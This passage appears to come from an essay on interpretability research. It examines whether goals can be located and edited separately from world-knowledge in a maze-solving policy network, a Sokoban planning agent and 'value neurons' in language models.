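These results show that an observer who controls the goal can recover world-knowledge from an agent's behaviour, but not that the network stores this knowledge separately from its goals. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy their theorem. To update that table for a closed bridge, an engineer would have to rewrite the entries for every route that crosses it.

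### Moving the target in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to directly edit a goal in a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two paths diverged, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. The network thus pursued different goals in different mazes, and being close to the cheese made it more likely to go there.

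About halfway through the network, information passes through 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The most probable action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place, so the channels also carry some other information.

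Raising one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, Mini and colleagues took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 at each step, an agent has only a 1.3% chance of making ten correct moves in a row. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location. The edits worked best for targets near the usual path to the top right corner.

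The edited agent could still navigate the corridors, so its knowledge of the walls must have stayed largely intact. The edits also worked in many different mazes, which partly meets the requirement that a change carry over to other settings.

Because the channels mark where the cheese is, the edits may have given the agent a false belief about the cheese without changing its goal. Mini and colleagues describe the channels as goal representations. But they also found that subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. That fits a changed belief better than a changed goal. Watching what the agent does on arrival wouldn't show which had changed, because the edit stays in place at every step and the agent couldn't discover a mistaken belief. An edit that sent the agent to a different kind of object,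 while the channels still marked the cheese correctly, would be stronger evidence of a new goal.

The same network illustrates why finding a quantity in a network doesn't show that the network acts on it. In one example, the channels marked a position far from the top right corner, and the agent ignored it. A researcher could read the cheese's supposed position from the channels, but would be wrong to predict that the agent would go there.

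### Plans in an agent without a built-in model

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that has no built-in world model. Agents of this type still do better at the game than MuZero, and they improve with more time to compute.

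Bush and colleagues looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one set of probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another set predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and which way. Probes given the network's internal numbers did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what was needed to predict its own moves. Across the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

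To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's internal numbers to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to mark the first move of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with randomly initialised probes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

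| Part of the network edited | Agent's route: learned edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: learned edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Layer 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Layer 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

In the successful cases, the agent must have kept enough knowledge of the game to solve the level, and it still pursued the same aim. This is strong evidence that the routes influence what the agent does. But the edits only separated the plan from the goal and the knowledge, and didn't separate the goal from the knowledge. "Never" could also represent a belief that a square is impassable rather than a decision to avoid it.

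Someone who considers goals a kind of belief could cite a plan of this kind as support, because it resembles the self-fulfilling expectations of active inference. However, when a planned route turned out to be impossible, the agent replaced the route and kept trying to get the boxes onto targets, so the evidence changed its predictions about the route but not its goal.

Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different type of network. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

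### Value neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for something like a value function in language models. They recorded a model's internal activations before it began to answer a problem, and trained a small network to predict from them whether the answer would be correct. The predictions hardly got worse when they removed more than 99% of the inputs. They call the remaining inputs *value neurons*.

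The value neurons' predictions were only moderately good. Given one problem the model would solve and one it would not, they ranked the solvable one higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Predictions based only on the length of the question were right 62% of the time, and for one of the four models they were more accurate than the value neurons. The neurons may therefore partly represent how hard a question looks.

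Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero, in a model trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, its accuracy fell from 75.2% to 20.3% on average over four layers. With the same number of random neurons set to zero, it was 74.6%. They also compared tasks that require reasoning with tasks that require recalling facts, editing only the second layer:

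| Task | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This result only resembles the separation described at the start. The edit left the model's factual knowledge almost intact while damaging something connected with success. But "value" here means the predicted chance of success, which depends on the task and the model's abilities as well as on what counts as success. Like a soft value, it combines a goal with knowledge. The edit also made the model worse at pursuing its existing goal rather than giving it a different one.

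General damage could also explain much of the difference between the tasks. If the edit gave each step a 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step solution would succeed 37% of the time and a one-step recollection 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary. They note that the selection of neurons may not be stable from one probe to another, and that some of the neurons may have unusually large activity, which the network might need for other purposes.

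A second group, called *dopamine neurons*, predicts rises and falls in the chance of success as the answer progresses. The researchers used these neurons to choose among four candidate continuations after each paragraph. Accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choices and 63.5% for choices based on the log-ratio between the tuned and original models. This shows that the neurons contain useful information, but not that a model uses it when writing without such help. Setting the value neurons to zero also made the dopamine neurons in later layers lose their ability to predict, which is some evidence that the model uses such information internally.

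A clearer test would be to redefine success, for example by asking the same model to give convincing wrong answers to mathematics problems. If the value neurons represent progress towards the model's current aim, they should be most active when the model is likely to give a convincing wrong answer. If they represent how easy the problem is, they should respond as before.

### When the world changes too

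Changing the goal in a familiar environment is also an easier test than changing the environment. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier result by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a fan in a building always come on together. An agent can pursue any goal in that building without knowing which one triggers the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But if someone removes the lamp, the agent needs to know. An edit to the agent's goal could therefore work for every goal in the building and still lead to bad plans after the lamp is removed.

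Richens and colleagues also see a risk of circular reasoning when researchers edit a network's model of the world and check that its behaviour changes accordingly. An agent that responds correctly to every such edit must already represent what causes what, so using this test to prove that it has a causal model assumes much of the conclusion. Their own procedure avoids this problem by using only behaviour, but it can miss knowledge that the agent doesn't use, for instance because it plans badly. A probe might find that knowledge, but because the probe is trained on examples that the researcher labels, some of the knowledge it appears to find may be in the probe and not in the network.
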